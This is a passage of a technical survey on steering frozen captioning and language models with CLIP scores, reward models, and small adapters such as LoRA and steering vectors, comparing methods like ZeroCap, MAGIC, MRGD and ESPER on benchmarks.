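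Scoring unfinished text also caused problems for ZeroCap. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and ZeroCap never picked "zeb", so it kept describing zebras as striped animals. Tewel and colleagues reduced the problem with beam search, which carries several unfinished captions forward. They report a time of three seconds with five captions and 512 candidates on one Titan X graphics card.

ZeroCap can also describe a vector that doesn't come from a single photograph, since CLIP only needs a vector to compare with the text. Subtracting the vector of an American flag from that of a picture of Barack Obama, then adding that of a German flag, produced "Angela Merkel". Tewel and colleagues tested 320 such analogies, and the right word appeared among the first five words in 28% to 33% of cases, depending on the type of analogy. ClipCap, a captioner trained on image-caption pairs, scored 24%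 on analogies that matched leaders with countries and at most 5% on the other four types.

### High CLIP scores and low CIDEr

Tewel and colleagues compared ZeroCap with three trained captioners on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. CIDEr measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with the human-written ones, giving more weight to rare ones, and can exceed 100. The CLIPScore column uses Hessel and colleagues' rescaled metric, so a score of 0.87 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

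| Method | CIDEr | CLIPScore | RefCLIPScore | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 108.4 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,650 |
| CLIP-VL | 134.2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 2,464 |
| VinVL | 140.9 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1,125 |
| ZeroCap | 14.6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 8,681 |

ZeroCap has the best CLIPScore of the four methods but is far behind on CIDEr. Tewel and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr to style. The same group of annotators wrote COCO's training and test captions, so the trained captioners had learned their wording. For one picture, a trained captioner described a tray of food on a table, while ZeroCap produced "A flight meal being served on the Boeing 707". Even if it is correct, a caption like that shares few phrases with a plain description.

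But ZeroCap chose words to raise CLIP's score, and CLIPScore also uses CLIP, so a high CLIPScore was likely whether or not the captions were good. The Boeing 707 caption is an example, because a picture of a meal is unlikely to show which aircraft it was served on. Dalvi and Honavar (2026), in *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models*, agree that metrics like CIDEr undervalue good captions with unfamiliar wording, but they also describe ZeroCap as prone to hallucination, or describing things the image does not show.

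Tewel and colleagues point out that ZeroCap's gap is narrower on RefCLIPScore. Hessel and colleagues define this score as the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's similarity to the closest human-written one, so ZeroCap's high CLIPScore raises its RefCLIPScore. Working backward from the averages gives a similarity to the human captions of roughly 0.72 for ZeroCap and 0.85 to 0.89 for the others, a much wider gap.

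### MAGIC

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, replaced ZeroCap's gradient steps with a simple rule for choosing each token. Their method, MAGIC, considers GPT-2's 45 most probable tokens and takes the one with the highest score:

score(v) = 0.9 × p(v) − 0.1 × s(v) + 2 × m(v)

Here p(v) is GPT-2's probability for the token. To discourage repetition, s(v) measures the highest similarity between the token's hidden state and that of any earlier token. The term m(v) is a softmax over CLIP's scores for the 45 fragments. The weights are the ones Su and colleagues chose for COCO using validation data.

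The token-level rule described earlier adds the reward to the log-probability, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. MAGIC adds two probabilities instead, and GPT-2's term can never exceed 0.9. Leaving aside the repetition term, a token is selected whenever its m(v) exceeds every other candidate's by more than 0.45, however low its GPT-2 probability. GPT-2 mostly serves to narrow the choice to 45 candidates, and its probabilities settle the choice when several candidates fit the image about equally well.

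The scale of the CLIP scores also matters. Su and colleagues define m(v) as a softmax over inner products of CLIP's vectors, but they don't state a temperature. If the vectors have length one, a lead of 0.02 over 44 other candidates with equal scores would raise m(v) by less than 0.001, which is too little to influence most choices. The method presumably scales the inner products up before applying the softmax.

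Before freezing MAGIC's GPT-2 for captioning, Su and colleagues fine-tuned it for three epochs on the training captions, without the images. This took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card. For a fair comparison, they gave ZeroCap the same fine-tuned GPT-2.

| Method | CIDEr on COCO | CIDEr on Flickr30k | Speed relative to ZeroCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, image not used | 3.8 | 3.3 | 69.9 |
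| MAGIC's rule without the CLIP term | 7.7 | 8.9 | 50.4 |
| Training caption with the best CLIP score | 13.6 | 10.0 | not reported |
| ZeroCap | 34.5 | 16.8 | 1 |
| MAGIC | 49.3 | 20.4 | 26.6 |

The CLIP term raises CIDEr on COCO from 7.7 to 49.3, so the score carries information about the image into the text. Scoring the candidates with CLIP roughly halves generation speed, while ZeroCap's gradient steps make generation about 50 times slower.

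These results also help to explain ZeroCap's low CIDEr. Replacing the original GPT-2 with one that had learned COCO's style raised ZeroCap's score from 14.6 to 34.5, though the two figures come from different papers and the set-ups may differ in other ways. Style was therefore probably a large part of the problem, but not all of it, because the training caption with the highest CLIP score is in exactly the right style and still reaches only 13.6.

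MAGIC also depends on the style of the captions used to fine-tune its language model. Its CIDEr score on COCO fell from 49.3 to 18.3 when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Flickr30k's captions instead of COCO's. The drop was much smaller on Flickr30k, from 20.4 to 17.5, when GPT-2 was fine-tuned on COCO's captions. In the same paper, captioners trained on pairs of images and captions score above 110 on COCO, so CLIP guidance was an easy way to caption images without such pairs, but it performed much worse than training on them.

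Su and colleagues collected human ratings only for a different task, writing short stories from a title. MAGIC picked an image that matched the title from a set of 3.3 million, then used it to steer a GPT model already fine-tuned on stories. Five graders rated stories for 200 titles on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistency with the title rose from 2.86 without the image to 3.20 with it, compared with 3.77 for human-written stories, and fluency hardly changed (3.72 and 3.76). For example, given the title "Sand Volleyball", the unguided model wrote about a rainy day in the park, while MAGIC wrote about a game on the beach.

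Both methods call CLIP for every word of every caption. ESPER, a system from the same period, avoids this by using CLIP scores to train a small adapter in advance.

Dalvi and Honavar's HDFLIM also uses a frozen language model, the much stronger Qwen3-4B. For each word and position, it stores a summary of the images and preceding text that went with that word in 13 million captions. Building these summaries takes one pass through the data and no gradient steps. To write a caption, HDFLIM looks for words whose summaries match the current image and text, adds a small contribution from Qwen's own predictions, then uses CLIP-style scores to choose among the candidates. Dalvi and Honavar report that it matches fully trained vision-language models on CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore, but it has an advantage on these metrics because it selects its words by a similar score.

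### Checking models that already take images

In current captioners, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model takes as input alongside the text, so they do not need CLIP to identify what is in the picture. These vision-language models write fluent, detailed descriptions but sometimes mention objects that are not there. An outside score can help catch these errors.

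Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and CHAIR, a metric that compares the objects named in a caption with those people have labelled in the image. CHAIR gives the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. Since it does not use CLIP, it is a more independent test of CLIP guidance than CLIPScore.

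In *Seeing is Believing*, Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024) first checked whether CLIP could recognise sentences with invented objects. Across three vision-language models, such sentences became more common toward the end of a description. The first invented object was also more likely to appear in a later sentence, so early errors leading to later ones cannot fully explain the trend. The models' own probabilities were unreliable for identifying the wrong sentences, especially late in the text, while CLIP scores remained useful throughout.

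Their method, CLIP-Guided Decoding, searches sentence by sentence:

1. Keep up to three unfinished descriptions.
2. Sample three possible next sentences for each, giving up to nine longer descriptions.
3. Score each description by 0.99 × (average CLIP score of its sentences) + 0.01 × (average log-probability of its tokens).
4. Keep the best three and repeat until they are complete, then return the best one.

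The weights look extreme because the two quantities have different scales. A 0.01 lead in CLIP score offsets a difference of about one nat per token in log-probability, so CLIP scores still determine most of the choices. The vision-language model writes every candidate sentence, which keeps the text fluent. Scoring whole sentences also avoids ZeroCap's problem with "zeb".

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO. The guiding model is SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP.

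| Descriptions kept × sentences sampled | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 44.7% | 13.1% | 3.8 |
| 1 × 3 | 37.7% | 9.9% | 7.1 |
| 1 × 5 | 34.5% | 9.0% | 10.2 |
| 3 × 3 | 29.7% | 8.1% | 19.1 |
| 3 × 5 | 28.4% | 6.8% | 29.8 |

Little of the reduction in invented objects came from the captioner mentioning fewer objects overall. With the 3 × 3 setting, the average description shortened only from 80 to 77 words, and the share of real objects it covered fell from 81.3% to 79.0%. When Deng and colleagues removed the CLIP term and ranked candidates by log-probability alone, the results were close to greedy decoding, so the improvement came from CLIP rather than the search itself.

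The guiding model can already be part of the system. LLaVA-1.5 uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models as its image encoder, and guidance from that model reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 32.8%. Deng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning LLaVA weakened the link between image and text that CLIP had learned. It may also be easier to judge whether a finished sentence fits an image than to write one that does. On a broader set of questions about images, guidance improved most skills but worsened answers about spatial relations, which CLIP is known to handle poorly.

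The method in *See Fair, Speak Truth* (Azeez, Deria and colleagues, 2026) reduces invented objects without an outside scorer, by changing how much attention the model gives to large and small objects as it generates text. It lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 48.0% to 39.7%. This is a smaller reduction than with CLIP-Guided Decoding, though the two papers' baselines differ.

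### Reward models trained to catch invented objects

CLIP learned to match images with web text, so a reward model trained on examples of invented objects should detect them better than CLIP does. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*. They considered building their reward model on CLIP, but its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, too few for the long descriptions in their training data. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared correct captions averaging 150 words with altered versions. In 43% of 22,000 pairs, the alteration came after CLIP's limit, so both versions got the same score. CLIP-Guided Decoding largely avoids the limit by scoring each sentence separately.

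Mañas and colleagues built their reward model on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of descriptions, one with invented objects and one without. Two extra terms in the loss pull the better description's score toward 1 and the other's toward 0. Training took about nine minutes on eight H100 processors. The reward model scored the better description higher in 82% of held-out pairs, and in 68% of pairs from a dataset it had not trained on.

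A second reward measures completeness. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and the reward is the fraction of them that the description mentions. Mañas and colleagues call the whole method multimodal reward-guided decoding, or MRGD. It samples 30 candidates for each sentence, scores them by w × accuracy reward + (1 − w) × completeness reward, and keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The user sets w for each request without retraining.

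| Method (LLaVA-1.5 on COCO) | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 48.9% | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| CLIP-Guided Decoding | 37.5% | 9.5% | 80.1% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 22.5% | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 32.6% | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 73.4% | 24.2% | 85.2% |

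Guidance with the trained reward left roughly half as many errors as CLIP guidance. MRGD benefits from using 30 candidates per sentence, compared with CLIP-Guided Decoding's default of nine, but this is not the main reason for the difference. With only ten candidates, MRGD still reduced the share of invented objects to 5.8%.

At w = 0, the reward credits captions for mentioning real objects but does not penalize invented ones, and nearly three quarters of the captions contain an invented object. One description of a hillside included a train car, several people and a bridge that were not in the image. At w = 0.25, MRGD makes fewer errors than greedy decoding and also covers slightly more real objects.

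The same reward models also reduced invented objects in newer vision-language models, although better models leave less to correct. Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already been fine-tuned with DPO, invented objects in 20.5% of captions, and MRGD at w = 1 reduced this to 15.5%. For the small SmolVLM-2, the rate fell from 20.1% to 14.4%. With LLaVA-1.5, MRGD took 14.8 seconds per description, or 6.8 seconds with ten candidates, compared with 1.4 seconds for greedy decoding.

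Choosing a sentence every few dozen tokens still allows errors within the sentence. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead trains a small vision-language model whose next-token probabilities serve as the reward. At each position, the method multiplies the large model's probability for every token by the small model's probability raised to the power β, so one call to the small model scores the whole vocabulary, as with FaRMA.

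In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined 500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5 and found that invented objects were most common at the start of each phrase. Their method, PSRD, therefore tries the five most probable first tokens for each phrase, has the model finish the phrase from each, and keeps the version with the highest reward. If no version reaches a threshold, PSRD also penalises tokens that the model would predict from a distorted image, since those tokens probably reflect learned word patterns rather than the picture.

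PSRD's reward model is a version of CLIP retrained without human labels. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA describe clean and noisy images, sometimes with prompts that encouraged speculation. They then asked LLaVA whether each phrase matched the clean image, and used its answers and confidence to train CLIP to score accurate phrases above invented ones. This raised CLIP's accuracy at classifying phrases from 75.0% to 80.5% on one test and from 68.9% to 72.0% on another. LLaVA's descriptions improved when guided by a reward model trained on its own judgments, which supports the idea that checking a description is easier than writing one.

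On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that mentioned an invented object fell from 46.3% to 10.1%. On AMBER, another benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, and coverage of real objects fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. Most of the gain came from choosing among first tokens. With only one first token, the error rate on AMBER stayed above 8% at every penalty strength tested, and with three it was about 7%. Coverage fell further for LLaVA-Next, from 55.8% to 45.3%, which Zhang and colleagues call a slight reduction, but rose for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

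In Zhang and colleagues' results table, 3.9% of the objects PSRD mentions on AMBER are invented, compared with 4.4% for MRGD. But the MRGD figures in the table are identical to those Mañas and colleagues reported for SmolVLM-2. For LLaVA-1.5 at w = 1, Mañas and colleagues reported 3.4% and coverage of 52.4%, both better than PSRD's results. PSRD's advantage is that it needs no human preference data. Both sets of results cover only objects, which are easy to check automatically, and Mañas and colleagues leave errors in colour, number and position to future work.

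## Training a small adapter while the language model stays frozen

ESPER (2022) uses CLIP's scores to train a small network that turns an image into input for GPT-2, whose weights stay fixed. After training, the scores are no longer needed. CLIP's image encoder runs once per image, and GPT-2 writes the caption at nearly its normal speed.

### ESPER's training loop

*Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-layer network that converts CLIP's vector for an image into ten vectors, each the same size as the embeddings that represent tokens at GPT-2's input. GPT-2 processes these vectors before the text, as if they were ten extra words, although they need not match any real words. The system has 8 million trainable weights and 300 million frozen ones, according to the conference version, *Fusing Pre-trained Language Models with Multimodal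 Prompts through Reinforcement Learning*.

Training repeats four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns a photograph into a vector, and the network turns that vector into ten input vectors.
2. GPT-2 samples a text that continues from them.
3. CLIP scores the finished text against the photograph.
4. PPO changes the network's weights to make texts with higher-than-expected rewards more probable.

The training data are images without captions. The main reward is

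r = 50 × cosine − 10

so texts with cosines of 0.25 and 0.30 get rewards of 2.5 and 5. Yu and colleagues chose the two constants to give the reward a mean of roughly zero and a variance of roughly one. This implies that the sampled texts had an average cosine of about 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The factor of 50 sets the weight of the CLIP score against the terms that keep the text fluent.

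### Why the score cannot train the network directly

CLIP is differentiable, but it scores finished captions, which GPT-2 produces by sampling discrete tokens. A tiny change to the ten input vectors slightly changes the tokens' probabilities, but it doesn't change a caption GPT-2 has already sampled or that caption's score. The score therefore has no useful derivative with respect to the vectors.

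Reinforcement learning works with the probability of the sampled text instead, which does change smoothly. Write φ for the network's weights, h for the ten vectors and b for the expected reward. The basic estimate of the gradient is

gradient = average over sampled texts of (r − b) × ∇ log p(y | h), with ∇ taken with respect to φ

Suppose GPT-2 samples the two texts above and the expected reward is 3.75. The text with the cosine of 0.30 earns 1.25 more than expected and the other earns 1.25 less, so the update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. PPO also limits how far one batch can change these probabilities. A separate value model with the same architecture as the captioner predicts the expected reward.

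Computing ∇ log p(y | h) requires a backward pass through GPT-2, even though its weights are frozen. Freezing a weight only stops the optimiser from updating it. If a layer multiplies its input by a fixed weight of 3, raising the output by 0.3 requires raising the input by 0.1, and calculating this doesn't require changing the weight. Backpropagation repeats this calculation through every layer of GPT-2 until it reaches the ten vectors, then continues into the network that produced them, whose weights can change.

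### The terms that keep the text fluent

A network trained only to raise CLIP's score could lead GPT-2 to write incoherent text that CLIP happens to rate highly. Yu and colleagues added three terms to the reward:

- A KL term penalises text that the image-guided model finds much more probable than the original text-only GPT-2 does.
- A likelihood term penalises tokens that are very improbable without the image. The threshold is 70 nats divided by the text's length. In a text of 20 tokens, it applies to tokens with a probability below about 3%.
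- A repetition penalty counts repeated words, pairs of words and triples of words, or more exactly tokens.

With the KL term alone, the ideal distribution for each image would be the reward-tilted distribution, with text-only GPT-2 as the frozen model. ESPER trains one network to approximate these distributions for all images.

Later experiments confirm that CLIP-based rewards need such terms in long training runs. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) trained captioners with CLIP-based scores as the reward, and the captions became repetitive and ungrammatical. Adding a reward for grammar improved the captions.

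### What the reward and the text tuning contributed

Yu and colleagues tested ESPER with two versions of GPT-2. One was the ordinary pretrained model. They fine-tuned the other on text in several styles, including COCO's captions without their images, then froze it and trained the network. The network's design comes from *ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021), which trained it on image-caption pairs.

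| Method | GPT-2 tuned on caption text first | CIDEr on COCO | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap | no | 14.6 | 65 |
| ZeroCap | yes | 34.5 | 65 |
| MAGIC | yes | 49.3 | 3 |
| ESPER | no | 29.1 | 0.65 |
| ESPER | yes | 78.2 | 0.65 |
| ClipCap with GPT-2 frozen, trained on pairs | no | 94.4 | not reported |

Text tuning accounts for the rise from 29.1 to 78.2, but it could not have produced that score by itself. In the MAGIC experiments, a GPT-2 tuned on COCO captions scored at most 7.7 without CLIP's guidance. The network learned from the reward to convey what is in the picture. Text tuning taught GPT-2 to phrase captions as COCO's annotators do, which raises CIDEr scores considerably. ESPER also did much better than ZeroCap and MAGIC when all three used the same kind of tuned GPT-2. Part of that advantage may come from training on COCO's images, which the other two methods do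 not use.

The model that scored 78.2 was frozen only in a limited sense. Its weights differ from those of the pretrained GPT-2, though no images or CLIP scores were used to change them. Only the score of 29.1 comes from using the reward with GPT-2 exactly as OpenAI released it.

ClipCap scored 94.4 using a network of the same design, trained on image-caption pairs to make the frozen GPT-2 write in COCO's style. This shows that GPT-2 was not what limited ESPER's score. CLIP's score is little higher for COCO's style than for any other accurate wording, so training on it did little to push ESPER's network toward that style.

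Yu and colleagues also used ESPER's trained network as the starting point for ordinary supervised training on image-caption pairs. With GPT-2 frozen, this reached a CIDEr score of 103.1, compared with 94.4 from a random start. They attribute the gain to reinforcement learning, but the higher-scoring run also used a GPT-2 already tuned on caption text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

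Training ESPER took about two days on one graphics card. Yu and colleagues' timings suggest that ESPER's faster captioning makes up for this training time after about 2,700 captions compared with ZeroCap, and after about 74,000 compared with MAGIC. They measured 65 seconds per caption for ZeroCap, but its developers reported three, so the exact saving depends on the set-up.

### Other styles and other senses

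Training on pairs also limits the network to producing the kind of text in the pairs. To measure this, Yu and colleagues collected 4,800 short texts about 1,000 COCO images, written as blog posts, social media posts, instructions, stories or news. With the ordinary GPT-2 and a prompt naming the style, ESPER reached an average CIDEr of 12.8. ClipCap scored 5.0 with these prompts and 7.2 without them. All the scores are low, but ESPER's advantage supports the claim that training by reward preserves more of the frozen model's range than training on literal captions.

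The frozen model's preserved range does not always produce sensible text. Given a picture of luggage and the prompt "Recipe:", ESPER began with the instruction "Make a bag of luggage". The output followed the format and the picture but was not a recipe.

Replacing CLIP with Wav2CLIP, a similar model for sound, turns ESPER into a captioner for audio clips, but the results were much weaker than for images. In the conference version, ESPER scored 2.84 with the ordinary GPT-2 and 7.92 with the caption-tuned one. ZeroCap scored 6.21 with the same audio scorer and a caption-tuned GPT-2, so ESPER's large advantage over it on images nearly disappeared. The 2022 preprint gave slightly higher scores for ESPER, 4.68 and 9.54. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the reward, since Wav2CLIP learned from a smaller dataset with much less varied language than CLIP's.

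### Adapting to one image at a time

The reward can also update an adapter while the system is in use. *Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts already trained captioners separately for each new image, using a method called reinforcement learning with CLIP feedback (RLCF).

Their captioners use a frozen language model, OPT-125M, and a projector that turns CLIP's image vector into input vectors. The projector is a transformer with about 43 million parameters, and it is the only part that changes:

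1. The captioner produces several candidate captions for the image, six or ten depending on the captioner.
2. A larger CLIP model scores each one, and RLCF subtracts the candidates' average score.
3. REINFORCE, the method that MISVO also uses, adjusts the projector to make above-average captions more probable.
4. After four such updates, the captioner writes its final caption.
5. The projector returns to its original weights before the next image.

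Subtracting the average matters because CLIPScore is never negative, so raw scores would push up the probability of every candidate, including the bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained the captioners on COCO and tested them on other datasets. For the version of ClipCap trained on image-caption pairs, the CIDEr score rose from 49.3 to 56.6 on Flickr30k, and from 54.6 to 63.8 on the part of NoCaps whose objects do not appear in COCO. CapDec, a captioner trained only on text, gained about four to five points on each test.

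RLCF uses no fluency terms, although earlier work had found that CLIPScore did not work as the only reward. RLCF can probably do without these terms because it makes only four small updates to a good captioner before resetting it, so the text has little chance to degrade. ESPER trains for up to 50 passes through the data, which gives it far more opportunity to exploit the scorer.

The main results omit the simplest alternative, returning the candidate that CLIP scores highest, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires updating the projector. RLCF also lacks ESPER's main advantage because it generates and scores candidates repeatedly for every image.

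The parameters that RLCF updates depend on the task. For image classification, where there is no language model, it adjusts either a short trained prompt or the image encoder of the CLIP model that classifies the images. Adjusting the image encoder raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, from 47.9% to 73.7%, while the larger CLIP model that supplied the reward reached 68.8% by itself. Zhao and colleagues explain that the reward model scores only the classifier's top guesses, so its mistakes do not simply replace the classifier's correct answers. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) later combined the same reward with a different adaptation method and outperformed RLCF by 0.36% on average.

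### How much a low-rank adapter has to hold

An adapter for images has to be fairly large because it supplies information that the language model lacks. Mokady and colleagues found that the adapter's capacity matters a great deal when GPT-2 is frozen. With GPT-2 frozen, they measured a CIDEr score on COCO of 92.4 for the two-layer network and 113.1 for a transformer. The transformer's score was lower, at 109.8, when they also fine-tuned GPT-2.

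If the prompt already contains all the information, the adapter only has to change how the frozen model uses it. Such an adapter can take several forms. A trained prompt adds vectors at the input, as ESPER does, but uses the same ones every time. A trained prefix adds keys and values at every layer. A steering vector is added to a hidden state. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the effect of a weight matrix W without altering the stored matrix:

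W′ = W + BA

A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 8,192. The original weights are frozen in the sense that training never overwrites them, so removing BA restores the original model. While the adapter is attached, though, the model computes with different weights.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on math problems, with a reward for correct answers. Even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on two datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. *Tina* (2025) used LoRA in the same way to train small reasoning models cheaply.

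Thinking Machines had expected this result because a reward contains little information. A reward that marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit, however many tokens the answer has. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. In supervised training, a worked solution carries information in every token. LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on supervised datasets too large for the adapter's capacity, and it did worse when applied only to the attention layers.

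The argument is less exact for a reward model or CLIP, whose scores can take many values and so can carry more than one bit. Still, a single score for a whole text contains much less information than the text.

### One trained vector per layer

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trains only one steering vector per layer, which comes to about 131,000 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. After training, these vectors stay the same for every prompt and position, whereas MISVO optimises new vectors for each prompt. The reward was 1 if the model put the correct answer in a box and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

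| Model | Test | Before training | Steering vectors | LoRA (rank 4) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
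| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The steering vectors achieved most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every case, but usually scored a few percentage points lower. When trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH dataset, however, three of the four models scored higher with steering vectors than with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues attribute this to the regularising effect of changing so few parameters.

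Some of the gains are probably larger than the improvement in reasoning. A model that scores below 2% before training may often solve a problem but fail to put the answer in a box. Much of the increase would then come from learning the required format.

In a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector at a single layer and found that the learned change can be simple. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and the fully trained one. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

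The effect was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the last-layer vector promoted the word "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors at earlier layers were harder to describe with a single word. The Qwen vector at the second-to-last layer also promoted words such as "calculations" and symbols that begin a Python comment.

Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained on the Instruct version gave the base version only 28% of its own gain. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the Instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B worse. A trained vector is therefore much harder to reuse with another language model than the reward model used to train it.

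Training such vectors requires a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) used rates of 0.05 and 0.1 for vectors, compared with 0.00005 or less for full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate would probably make the vectors look much worse than they are.

### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the trained part much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the most important directions in each weight matrix and keeps them fixed. It builds the update from fixed random combinations of those directions, and training sets only how much of each combination to add. Many layers can share the same few trained numbers, so as few as 13 can change the whole network.

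Reinforcement learning on only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes in 16-bit precision, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions was much less effective at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. This fits the argument about information, although the training texts also differed, since reinforcement learning used the model's own answers and supervised training used solutions from elsewhere.

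GSM8K is a fairly easy test, and the starting score of 76% depends on how the researchers prompted the model. In another experiment in the paper, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and the version with 13 trained parameters scored 91.8%. The table shows that experiment's average scores across six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest adapter | A few hundred parameters | About 100,000 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
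|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 46.1 (504) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 54.4 (392) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

Training thirteen parameters gave the 7B Instruct model about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training a few hundred gave it about 95%. The adapter fell further short of full fine-tuning on the specialised mathematics model. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, that model scored 40.0% with full fine-tuning and 30.0% with an adapter of 100,352 parameters. The full fine-tuning scores come from another research team's paper, so small gaps may reflect differences in set-up.

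The results also depend on the frozen model. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates, and that Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models for the same result. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the model had less to learn from the reward.

A small adapter saves memory and storage, and one server can hold many adapters at once. It reduces training computation much less, because the full model still has to generate every answer and pass gradients back through its layers.

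### Fixed vectors in image generators

The rewards in these mathematics experiments came from programs that check answers. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, also tested learned rewards, including PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. They worked with image generators rather than language models.

They began with generators that other teams had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. For each, they froze the original generator and fitted a set of steering vectors to make its predictions match those of the fine-tuned version. The vectors were the same for every prompt, yet they recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward on six image models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, while the fine-tuned version's LoRA adapter contained 18.8 million.

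That experiment used no reward, so it shows that a small set of vectors can reproduce the result of reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning can find them. Meral and colleagues then trained vectors from zero directly on the reward. These reached 103.6% of the fine-tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on a reward for writing requested text correctly in the image. In a study, 25 raters preferred the resulting images to those from the fine-tuned model 52% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

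A fixed vector can help a generator write different words for different prompts because it changes how the frozen network uses the prompt. When Meral and colleagues made the image part of the network use the original, unsteered representation of the prompt, only 20.5% of the gain in text accuracy and 10.5% of the gain in PickScore remained.

Where the trained parameters are placed matters as well as how many there are. Earlier researchers had fitted a single prompt vector to fine-tuned versions of the same generator, and it recovered only 7% to 32% of the gains from fine-tuning. Even with the weights frozen, the vectors fitted to a PickScore-tuned model had the same side effect as the fine-tuning, reducing the variety of images for a given prompt to about half its original level.

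Fixed vectors worked less well when the generator had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues compared them with adapters that had learned the faces of six fictional people from example pictures. The vectors achieved 68% to 83% of those adapters' improvement in likeness, and a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters as the vectors achieved more.

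## What a CLIP score rewards and what it misses

Using the CLIP score as a reward assumes that a higher score means a better caption. This holds fairly well for which objects a caption names, but much less well for how the objects are arranged, how many there are, and whether the sentence is grammatical. These gaps result from the task CLIP was trained on.

### Why contrastive training leaves gaps

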